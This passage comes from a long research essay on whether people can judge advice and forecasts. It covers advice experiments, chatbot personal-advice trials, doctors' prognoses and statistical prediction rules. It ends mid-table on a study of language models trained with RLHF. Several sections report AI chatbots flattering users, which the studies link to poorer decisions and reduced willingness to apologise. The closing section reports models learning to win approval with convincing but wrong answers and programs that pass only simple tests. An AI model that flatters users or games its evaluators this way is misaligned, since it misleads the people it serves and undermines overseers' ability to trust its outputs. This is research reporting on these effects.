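Some of the panel's broadest questions have no independent outcome, so answers to them are partly predictions of other experts' opinions. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, will count as having arrived if more than half the panellists agree that it has. Another question asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. It changed the wording after readers objected, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

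The early results also make underestimates easier to find than overestimates. A forecast of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 was clearly too low once AI passed that score in 2026, but a forecast for 2030 that is too high can't be identified until then. Questions whose deadlines have passed avoid this problem, and forecasters still underestimated AI progress on those in the 2022 tournament.

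## Can people recognise good advice before they have followed it?

People who take advice often don't find out whether it was good, because they never see what would have happened if they hadn't followed it. The programmers who misjudged how much AI sped them up had the same problem. Forecasters of public events, by contrast, usually find out whether they were right.

To find out whether people recognise good advice, researchers need to collect ratings of the advice, give it to some people at random and compare the ratings with how those people do. They also need a group without advice, because people improve with practice. Suppose players who receive a tip go from 10 points to 14 and say that it helped them a great deal. If players without a tip also go from 10 to 14, the tip did not help. Random assignment matters because keen people, who would have done well anyway, may seek out more demanding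 advice.

### Tips for a word game

Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022) came close to this design in *Tips From the Top*, using Word Scramble, a game in which players have 60 seconds to find words in a grid of 16 letters. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice*, 100 people played six rounds, wrote advice for later players and rated its quality. Another 2,085 people then played, and after the first round some of them received advice from a randomly chosen adviser while the rest received none.

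The best players thought they had given the best advice. Recipients agreed, even though nobody had told them how well their adviser played. But people advised by the best players did not improve more than people advised by the others. A study with darts had similar results.

Recipients seem to have mistaken quantity for quality. Two assistants who did not know the purpose of the research coded the advice for seven properties, including how authoritative, articulate and easy to act on it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people thought the advice was. The best players made more suggestions, but in this game the number was unrelated to how much the advice helped.

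The recipients judged how much the advice had helped after using it, so they had more to go on than someone who has only read it. But the tips for such a simple game may all have been about equally useful, in which case nobody could have picked out the best ones. Young (2022), in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*, adds that players with many suggestions might have benefited from them given more time. Levari and colleagues also studied advice on how to do something, so their results may not apply to advice on what to choose. For example, a successful investor who can't teach investing may still know what to buy.

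### Job programmes

People might judge help more accurately when it affects their income. In *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021) examined three American employment programmes that had run randomised experiments and asked participants whether the programme helped them. They used the experiments to estimate how much each programme changed outcomes for different kinds of participants, then checked whether those who gained more also rated the programme more highly.

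Smith and colleagues found essentially no relationship in two of the programmes. In the third, Connecticut's Jobs First, they found a modest positive one, particularly among older participants. They suspect the result was better there because the survey question was worded differently.

*Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* studied one of the programmes where participants' evaluations were unrelated to its estimated effect. It found that participants rated the programme more highly if they had received more intensive services or if their situation had improved since they joined. An invented example shows why improvement is a poor guide to a programme's effect. Ana joins while unemployed and earns $1,500 a month a year later, but similar people outside the programme earn $1,400. Ben goes from $1,000 a month to $1,300, while similar people outside the programme earn $900. Ana has much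 more reason to feel that the programme worked, but it raised her monthly income by $100 and Ben's by $400.

Imprecise estimates of each participant's gain weaken any correlation with the evaluations, so participants may have had somewhat more insight than the results suggest. They may also have valued things that employment records leave out, such as encouragement.

People judge advice better when results come quickly and they can compare them with the advice. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people answered general-knowledge questions with either a good or a poor adviser and received feedback as they went. Those with a good adviser moved 52% of the way from their first estimate to the adviser's, compared with 26% for those with a poor one. Participants had therefore learned something about whom to trust, but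 they learned it from the adviser's record rather than from reading a single piece of advice.

Advice can also help people who judge its quality imperfectly. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants adjusted too little to signs of how good the advice was, but taking it almost always improved on their initial performance.

### Personal advice from a chatbot

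Advice about health, work or relationships may take weeks to have any effect. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of the UK population, to talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They randomly assigned most of them to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and about a ninth to discuss a hobby or interest.

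Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem with the chatbot said they had followed its advice. In the hobby group, whose chatbot also made suggestions, 59.5% said they had followed them. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice.

Despite this, talking about a problem did not improve well-being more than talking about a hobby. Immediately after the conversation, the problem group felt somewhat worse than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared, with an estimate of −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04) on a score that combined several questionnaires.

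People who followed the advice gained more in well-being than people who didn't, by 0.11 among those who had discussed a problem and by 0.17 in the hobby group. In both groups, they were also more likely to say that the advice had made them feel better. But participants chose whether to follow the advice, and those ready to make a change might have felt better anyway.

The trial can't rule out that the advice helped some people. Even if following the advice caused the whole gain of 0.11, getting 16 more people in every 100 to follow it would raise the average by only about 0.02, which is too little for the trial to detect. The trial also had no comparison group of people who had no conversation. Still, it suggests that people's readiness to act on a chatbot's personal advice is poor evidence that the advice will make them noticeably happier.

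The trial also used a filter, which ordinary users lack, to block harmful advice. The researchers trained it on ratings by clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors. These professionals often disagreed when they rated harm on a five-level scale, with kappas between 0.11 and 0.35 depending on the subject. Having an expert read the advice may therefore not settle whether it is good, at least on a scale this fine.

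A smaller study, *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), compared people's ratings of health advice with their physical activity. Participants used three versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot. They found the version without empathy the most useful and were the most inclined to follow its advice, but they walked more with the standard version. The differences were small, however. Average intentions to follow the advice ranged from 4.23 to 4.36 out of 5, with an uncertainty of about 0.2 on each, so the mismatch could easily be due to chance.

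### Advice that flatters

A chatbot is sycophantic if it excessively agrees with or flatters its users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on how this affects people in a quarrel, and the version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added a third. The researchers also tested 11 AI models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the cases where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

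In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The table shows the estimated effect of the flattering version, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
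|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants gave higher ratings to replies that made them less willing to apologise or make amends. In an exploratory analysis of letters they wrote to the other person, 50% of participants who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

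These are intentions that people stated immediately, not long-run outcomes. Nobody checked whether the participants later apologised or whether their relationships suffered. Their annoyance might have faded within a day, or a friend might have changed their minds. It is also unclear whether being more willing to apologise was always better. Forum users had judged the person in the imagined quarrels to be at fault, but some participants may have been in the right in their own quarrels.

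The flattering reply was compared with one that disapproved of what the participant had done, so the effect may have come partly from criticism making people more apologetic, not only from flattery making them less so. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) instead used a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, participants did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, after a single flattering conversation than after a neutral one. Blame is not the same as willingness to apologise, but this result is a reason to doubt that flattery alone caused the effects in the table.

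Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer study, in which they assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. They asked those with a chatbot to have 12 conversations with it about personal matters, often involving possibly unwise actions. People with the flattering chatbot found the conversations more helpful and said they were more likely to act on its advice. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). They did not spend less time with other people.

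This was a secondary measure and the difference was small. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random person from the flattered group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time. We also can't tell from the study whether flattered people made worse decisions about their jobs or friendships.

Sycophancy can harm performance on tasks with a clear result. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), beginners used a chatbot to help them debug machine-learning programs. Those who used a highly sycophantic version did poorly, as it reinforced their misconceptions and led them to rely on it too much. Most participants said they had not noticed the sycophancy.

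Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and a separate set that users had rated. They looked for exchanges that might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values, for example by scripting their messages to a partner. Severe cases were rare, but users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to exchanges with a moderate or severe risk of such effects. Some users sent messages Claude had written and later told it they regretted doing so. Others may have regretted it without saying so, or been glad, so these accounts don't show how often the advice turned out badly.

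### Comfort and clarity

People also ask for advice to feel understood or to get their thoughts in order, and they can tell straight away whether a conversation has done that. Their immediate ratings may be accurate about these benefits, even if not about the results of following the advice. Someone grieving or waiting for a medical result may need comfort more than a plan. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially about negative subjects. Whether the benefit lasted is not known.

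Ibrahim and colleagues found that people can partly separate comfort from useful information. Participants rated a flattering chatbot higher than a neutral one for emotional support, recognition of their strengths and certainty about what to do next, but not significantly higher for practical advice or new perspectives. When 500 people tried three chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

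So people may prefer flattery without mistaking it for good advice. But a single rating of "quality" or "helpfulness" can't be used to tell whether someone valued the comfort or the advice, and a developer who trains a chatbot on such ratings may get one that comforts people when they need a warning. Comfort can also influence what people do. The flattered participants, for example, felt readier to act on what the chatbot had told them.

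Developers could ask users separately whether a conversation was comforting and whether the advice was useful. Users are the best judges of their own comfort, but their answers about usefulness would still need checking against results.

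## How accurate are doctors' forecasts, and do statistical rules beat them?

A patient deciding whether to start another round of chemotherapy may want to know how long they are likely to live. The doctor's answer is a prognosis, a forecast of how an illness will turn out. Researchers can check it against the date of death, which is much less open to dispute than whether advice was useful. A prognosis isn't quite a judgment of a step's long-run value, because it predicts how the patient will fare, not how much a particular treatment will add. But both require forming an expectation about the future from many incomplete signs.

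### How long terminally ill patients live

In *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Christakis and Lamont (2000) collected forecasts for 468 patients entering five hospice programmes in Chicago. They telephoned the 343 referring doctors and asked how long each patient would live. The doctors gave these estimates to the researchers, not the patients, so they had little reason to soften them. Half of the patients died within 24 days.

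Christakis and Lamont called a forecast accurate if the patient lived for between 67% and 133% of the predicted time, or about 20 to 40 days for a forecast of 30 days. Only 20% of the forecasts were accurate, while 63% were too optimistic and 17% too pessimistic. Even when the range was widened to between half and double the predicted time, only 34% were accurate.

On average, predicted survival was 5.3 times actual survival, but patients who died very quickly inflate this figure. For example, a patient expected to live 60 days who dies after two contributes a ratio of 30. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) lists the median forecast in the Chicago study as 77 days, about three times the median survival.

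The study may have understated the doctors' optimism. Doctors usually refer patients to a hospice only when they think death is fairly near, so patients whose doctors were too hopeful to refer them never entered the sample. Christakis and Lamont also had to leave out 117 patients who died before the researchers heard about them or reached their doctors.

Longer forecasts overestimated survival by much more. Forecasts of up to 30 days averaged about 1.9 times the actual survival, and those of more than 180 days averaged about 19 times. Some of this difference comes from grouping forecasts by length, because the longest forecasts for a group of dying patients will include the most overoptimistic ones.

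The doctors were also poor at telling which patients would live longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.28 with actual survival, enough to pick the longer-lived of two patients about 59% of the time if forecasts and survival times both followed bell curves. Clinicians in a Japanese study of 2,036 cancer patients did much better, according to *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* (2020). Only 35% of their forecasts were accurate by the same standard, but the correlation with actual survival was 0.69, enough to pick the right patient about 75% of the time. The Japanese figure compares ranks, which limits the influence of a few extreme forecasts, so the two correlations may not be fully comparable. Still, clinicians can put patients in roughly the right order while badly misjudging how long they will live, as many people did when they forecast the results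 of the typing task.

### Does it help to know the patient?

Christakis and Lamont concluded that doctors who knew a patient better were more likely to be wrong. They suggested getting a second opinion from a doctor who had less contact with the patient and so might be less personally invested in the outcome. But attachment to a patient should make a doctor too hopeful, whereas they reported that each additional year a doctor had known the patient raised the odds of a too-pessimistic forecast, rather than an accurate one, by 12% (confidence interval 2% to 22%).

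Other evidence doesn't clearly support their conclusion either. White and colleagues describe a study in which the length of the relationship made no difference, but nurses who had assessed the patient within the past 24 hours were more accurate than other nurses. Recent contact can reveal that a patient is getting worse, whatever effect a long relationship has on accuracy.

Experience may help somewhat. In Chicago, the most experienced quarter of doctors were less likely to make either kind of error. But among the 42 studies that White and colleagues reviewed, several found no benefit from experience, and no profession was consistently more accurate than the others.

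When clinicians chose from a list of survival periods, they were right between 23% and 78% of the time across studies. These figures are hard to compare because the lists differed in length, but accuracy could be low even with a short list. In one study, two highly experienced cancer doctors predicted whether each patient would live for more or less than four weeks. They were right 32% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, though the study had only 94 forecasts.

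### Asking for a chance instead of a date

A single number of days doesn't show how unsure a doctor is, and doctors seem to do better when they can give a probability. White and colleagues found three studies in which clinicians estimated each patient's chance of living for six months. When one patient survived that long and another did not, the clinicians had given the survivor the higher chance about 74% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a small study of 39 patients, doctors scored 75% on this measure for survival to three months but 57% for survival to one year.

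Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005), in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, asked cancer specialists to estimate, for each of 102 people with incurable cancer, the survival times that 10%, half and 90% of similar patients would reach. These estimates were well calibrated. For example, 10% of the patients died before the time that the specialists expected 90% to reach.

Asking about "similar patients" may have encouraged the specialists to take the outside view. But their patients also lived longer (a median of 12 months) than those in Chicago, so the form of the question may not explain all of the difference. Good calibration also doesn't show that the specialists could tell which patients would live longer.

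Clinicians fail to predict many deaths that are only days away. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (2022) reports forecasts for 1,833 patients with advanced cancer. For each patient, a doctor and a nurse agreed on a forecast of survival for days, weeks, or months or longer, and these forecasts were right 61.9% of the time. Doctors working alone predicted only 37% of the deaths that occurred within a week. When they did predict death within a week, they were right 77% of the time. Nurses had similar results. Families who wait for a firm warning before travelling to the bedside will therefore often not get one.

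Clinicians can also ask themselves the "surprise question", which is whether they would be surprised if the patient died within the next year. Gupta, Burgess and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis*, combined data on 68,829 patients from 56 groups. Clinicians had answered "no" for 69% of the patients who died in the period under study. This figure, called sensitivity, isn't enough to judge how well the question works, because a clinician who answered "no" for every patient would score 100%.

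How well a "no" predicts death also depends on the share of patients who die. For example, clinicians might answer "no" for 69% of the patients who will die within a year and for 20% (an invented figure) of those who won't.

| Setting | Deaths within a year per 1,000 patients | Patients with a "no" | Share of those patients who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| General clinic | 100 | 249 | 28% |
| Ward for advanced illness | 500 | 445 | 78% |

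Most patients whose clinician answers "no" to the surprise question will still be alive a year later. They may still benefit from a conversation about their wishes, which does little harm if the forecast is wrong, but a "no" would be a poor reason to stop treatment. Van Lummel, Ietswaard and colleagues (2022) add in *The utility of the surprise question* that the question's accuracy may vary with the period it covers, the kind of patient and the profession of the person answering.

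The question also doesn't specify a probability, so one doctor may be unsurprised by a death that had a 20% chance of happening, while another may be unsurprised only if it was more likely than not. White and colleagues excluded studies of the question from their review because clinicians can answer it without estimating how long a patient will live or the probability of survival.

### Meehl's question

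In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked how people should combine the facts about a case once they have collected them. They can weigh the facts in their heads, which he called clinical prediction, or they can use a statistical rule, a fixed formula that turns recorded facts into a forecast. A hospital could rely on doctors' observations and still use a formula to combine them.

A fair test has to give clinicians and the formula the same cases. If clinicians could skip the patients they felt unsure about, they would have an unfair advantage over a formula that has to forecast for everyone. The clinicians should also have at least as much information as the formula. Researchers should test the formula on cases they didn't use to build it, because a formula with many adjustable parts can fit chance patterns in one set of patients. Whoever records the outcomes should not know the forecasts.

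*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes an early medical example. In 1941, Wittman published a scale for predicting how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items ranged from the length of the illness to speculative impressions of the patient's character. Wittman chose the weights by judgment, based on earlier studies. Psychiatric staff made their own forecasts before treatment began.

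| Result of the treatment | Psychiatrists were right | Scale was right | Number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unimproved | 49% | 85% | 139 |
| Slightly improved | 34% | 46% | 31 |
| Improved | 36% | 75% | 51 |
| Much improved | 41% | 86% | 66 |
| Remission | 52% | 90% | 56 |

Across all the patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%, hardly better than the 41% they would have scored by predicting "unimproved" for everyone. A meeting of the therapy staff decided how well each patient had done, and Grove and Meehl think the earlier forecasts probably influenced those decisions, which would have favoured the psychiatrists somewhat. Many of the items on the scale were impressions of the kind psychiatrists form themselves, so the psychiatrists seem to have noticed useful things but combined them badly.

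Most comparisons are much closer than this one. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) reviewed research on predictions of health and human behaviour and found that rules were about 10% more accurate on average. In Grove and Meehl's summary of the same review, rules were clearly more accurate in 64 of 136 studies, clinicians were clearly more accurate in eight, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. A clear difference meant one about as large as being right 60% of the time instead of 50%. Rules also had a modest advantage across 67 mental health studies spanning 56 years, about 13% in the most rigorous comparisons.

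The eight wins for clinicians came from several fields and professions, so they give no reason to leave any particular kind of forecast to people. Grove and Meehl attribute the wins to chance and to the extra information clinicians often had. Clinicians' training and experience made little difference to how they compared with the rules.

Grove and Meehl argue that when a formula and an expert are equally accurate, the result should count in favour of the formula because it usually costs less. That is reasonable for sorting thousands of college applications, but a doctor already at the bedside can give an opinion in seconds, while a score may require a blood test. *The Prognosis in Palliative care Study II (PiPS2)* (2021) describes scores that predict whether cancer patients will live for 14 and 56 days without using a clinician's intuition. *Prognostic tools or clinical predictions* (2021)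 reports that, in the study that first developed them, the scores' risk categories were as accurate as the joint forecast of a doctor and a nurse. Such scores are most useful to staff who feel unsure or have nobody to consult.

Rules have a weaker record in diagnosing what a patient has now. In the few direct comparisons, rules were rarely better than doctors, and a rule that missed fewer cases generally raised more false alarms.

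### Adding up without fine-tuning

The formulas don't need to be sophisticated. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes formulas that give every fact the same weight. To build one, somebody chooses the facts that matter and decides whether each makes success more or less likely. The formula then converts each fact to a common scale and adds them up:

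score = z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ, where z = (value − average) / standard deviation

Scores need to be on a common scale before they are added. Dawes compares two applicants to a graduate school, one with an admissions test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers gives 753.3 and 683.7, so the grades have almost no effect. If the standard deviations are 70 points on the test and 0.3 points on the grade average, the first applicant is 1 standard deviation ahead on the test but 1.33 behind on grades, so the second applicant wins narrowly when the scores are put on that scale. This may explain why Grove and Meehl found that unweighted sums of raw scores did not work so well.

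Dawes compares the accuracy of several methods by how closely their predictions correlate with the outcome. The formulas in the random weights column used weights of random size, but each fact still counted in the right direction.

| What people had to predict | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, checked on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
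| Students' first-year grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of students in later years | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Formulas with equal weights beat the average judge in every comparison, and so did even those with random weights. Two of the comparisons involve grade predictions for the same 90 students, though, so they aren't independent confirmations. A formula that imitates a judge can also beat that judge, because it applies the same policy every time.

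The last comparison is weaker evidence than the two correlations suggest. Dawes could compare the admissions committee's ratings with later results for only 23 students. With so few, the committee's correlation of 0.19 has a confidence interval from about −0.24 to 0.56, which includes the 0.48 for the equal-weights formula. The committee had also used its ratings to choose the students, so range restriction probably lowered its correlation more than the formula's.

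Equal weights work because different sensible weights usually give similar answers. Suppose one formula counts X twice as heavily as Y, and another counts Y twice as heavily as X, where X and Y are unrelated facts on the same scale. The relative weight of the two facts differs by a factor of four, yet the formulas' scores correlate 0.8. The correlation is even higher when the facts tend to go together, as test scores and grades often do. Weights fitted to past cases can do better in principle, but estimating them reliably takes about 15 to 20 cases per fact. With fewer cases, the weights partly reflect chance.

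People still have to choose the right facts, and Dawes thinks experts are good at this but poor at combining them. He cites a study by Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Expert doctors recorded features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a formula using the recorded features did predict survival. The formula's weights were fitted to known survival times, which gave it an advantage. Even so, the doctors had clearly recorded useful information that their ratings didn't reflect.

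Even the best of 29 clinical psychologists did no better than the best-fitting formula at distinguishing psychosis from neurosis, though five did better than a formula with equal weights.

### What clinicians know and formulas don't

In most of the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, clinicians had all of the formula's information and more, yet they seldom predicted better than the formula. This counts against clinicians' common objection that they know things about a patient that no formula includes. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades after reading their files, seeing their results on several tests and interviewing them. A formula that used only school grades and one aptitude test did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. Extra facts help only if people give them roughly the right weight, and a vivid interview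 can distract from a dull but informative school record.

A more difficult objection is that statistical rules leave out rare facts that can settle a case. In Meehl's own example, a formula predicts that a person will go to the cinema tonight, but the person has just broken a leg. The formula doesn't include broken legs because they are so rare, yet anyone can see that this one matters more than everything in the formula.

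The objection is right about such cases, but clinicians also have to recognise them. Suppose a rule correctly predicts whether 800 of 1,000 patients will survive the year, and the doctor knows a decisive fact about 10 of the 200 patients it gets wrong. If the doctor overrules it only for those 10, accuracy rises from 80% to 81%. But if the doctor also mistakes 90 ordinary patients for exceptions and reverses their forecasts, about 73 correct forecasts become wrong and only 17 wrong ones become correct, so accuracy falls to about 75%.

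Average accuracy can't show how well clinicians handle rare cases, because 10 patients in 1,000 hardly affect it. The record suggests that clinicians gain little accuracy overall from being free to depart from a formula's logic. Dawes describes a hospital that stopped using a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, even though it had proved more accurate than clinicians. A formula's absurd mistakes are easier to remember than a clinician's, which may have looked sensible at the time. A hospital could keep the formula, let doctors overrule it for a few reasons agreed in advance, such as a new injury, and then check whether those exceptions improved the forecasts.

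### New hospitals and new models

Formulas can also fail when a hospital uses them on a different kind of patient. If one hospital scans only patients who are fit enough for surgery, a formula built on its records will associate having a scan with long survival. At a hospital that scans everyone, the formula will be too optimistic about frail patients, even if staff use it correctly.

Researchers often don't check for this. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* (2024) cites two earlier reviews of prediction in psychiatry, in which only 20% and 30% of the studies had tested their models on outside data. Many published accuracy figures therefore may not apply elsewhere. Equal weights avoid part of the problem because nobody tunes them to a particular hospital's patients, but they would not help with the scan, which means something different in the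 second hospital. Doctors who change hospitals may also carry over habits that no longer fit, and usually nobody measures how much less accurate their forecasts become.

Machine learning can find patterns that a simple sum would miss, but it has not always clearly beaten clinicians. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* (2024) compares forecasts of whether about 130 patients would stop harming themselves after treatment. A random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, was right 67% of the time and the clinicians 63%. Both did better than predicting that everyone would stop, which was right 49% of the time.

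The four-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to rule out a useful advantage for either the clinicians or the model. Adding the clinicians' forecasts to the model did not improve it, so there was no sign that they knew something important that was missing from the model. The clinicians were no more accurate when they felt confident, and they did not improve as they treated more patients. A random forest is much simpler than current AI models, so this trial is not much of a guide to how well those models would do.

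### Forecasts that make themselves come true

Like a funding decision, a prognosis can help bring about the outcome it predicts. Suppose 20 of 100 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest would recover if doctors kept treating them. The doctors expect no recovery in 60 patients and are wrong about five. If they keep treating everyone, those five recover and the records show five wrong forecasts. If they withdraw life support from all 60, all 60 die and the records show every one of those forecasts as correct, even though five of the patients would have recovered with treatment.

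Researchers can't find the five mistakes in the records. A formula built on the same records will predict certain death for patients with those symptoms, because nobody who had them stayed on treatment long enough to recover. If doctors rely on the formula to decide when to stop treatment, its forecasts will keep coming true. Testing it in a second hospital won't reveal the error if doctors there withdraw treatment from patients with the same symptoms. To find it, researchers would need to follow patients whose treatment continued despite a poor prognosis, or withhold the forecast from the doctors who decide on treatment.

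Excessive optimism also influences treatment. In a commentary published with Christakis and Lamont's study, the doctor Julia Smith recalls a woman with advanced breast cancer who came into hospital with bleeding in her stomach. Smith thought the bleeding was reversible and, not wanting to frighten her, did not discuss whether she would want resuscitation. That night the woman went into shock, and staff put her on a breathing tube in intensive care. The next day Smith and the woman's husband decided against further life-prolonging treatment. Smith believes her own wish to be optimistic prolonged the woman's dying.

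## How far do fluency, confidence and polish mislead judges?

The doctors who assessed biopsies for Hodgkin's disease recorded useful facts and then combined them badly. Judges can also go wrong by giving weight to features that have little to do with the outcome, such as how smoothly someone speaks or how finished a document looks. Researchers measure this by keeping the content the same and changing only its presentation. If people's judgments change but the outcome doesn't, they have given the presentation more weight than it deserves as a predictor.

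### Lectures that feel easy

Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*, showed students a 22-minute video lecture in which the same instructor was either strong, confident and deliberate or uncertain, hesitant and disengaged. The students then predicted their own test scores. *Effects of lecture fluency and instructor experience on students' judgments of learning* (2019) reports that a smooth lecture often raises students' estimates of how much they have learned but has no effect on how much they actually learn. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues came to the same conclusion in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*.

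The halting lecturer was also disengaged, so the experiment can't show which of these the students noticed. A single short video also can't show how a dull lecturer affects attendance over a term. A student choosing between two courses might have good reason to prefer the smoother speaker, even if one lecture from either teaches the same amount.

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned physics students to a lecture by an experienced, highly rated instructor or to an active class in which they worked on the material themselves. Both groups had the same content and handouts. Students in the active class learned more but felt they had learned less. According to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, some of them told the researchers that the class seemed "disjointed" and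 worried that nobody would correct their mistakes.

This experiment changed the teaching method as well as its appearance, so it isn't a pure test of polish. It does show that people can take ease as a sign of progress even when a harder method teaches them more. Deslauriers and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch between perceived and actual learning to the extra mental effort of active classes.

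Students don't always make this mistake. In a randomised trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt that they learned more from the active sessions. They already had degrees and at least a year of medical school, which may have made them better at judging their own learning. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, by contrast, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little.

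### An equation that means nothing

Mathematics can make research look rigorous to readers who can't follow it. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 people online who said they had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research reports. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence referred to a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

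| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation | 95% confidence interval (calculated from the reported figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

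The effect is modest. If the ratings follow bell curves, people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences would prefer the abstract with the equation about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the equation made no difference. Eriksson concludes that the effect was absent among people with medical degrees, but that group's 16 participants are too few to show this.

Participants who had read over 100 research reports were no less impressed by the equation than those who had read 10 to 100. Being able to recognise that the equation was out of place seems to have protected people, though the groups differed in more than their mathematical training. Eriksson cites a similar experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychology more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

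The added sentence also implied that the researchers had built a model, so some readers may have given them credit for extra work rather than being impressed by the symbols. Testing an abstract with an equally irrelevant sentence in plain English would have helped separate these explanations. Participants were paid $0.50 for about five minutes' work and may have read less carefully than reviewers would.

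Mathematics may mislead even experts when it is real. In the comparison of published AI methods, mathematically complex but inferior methods often seemed to mislead researchers, though the evidence for this was weak.

### AI answers trained to win approval

An AI model can learn which features people reward, whereas a lecturer's manner or a stray equation stays the same however people respond to it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model learns to produce answers the second scores highly. If people approve of false but convincing answers, training can make those answers more common.

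*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models that are now very outdated. One model chose between two answers to each question about a long story and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each of the first model's answers, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

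The training used three rewards. For the questions, one reward imitated earlier human judgments of similar arguments, and another imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. For programs, the third rewarded passing the two simplest tests of each problem.

| Task and reward | Rise in share of outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
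|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

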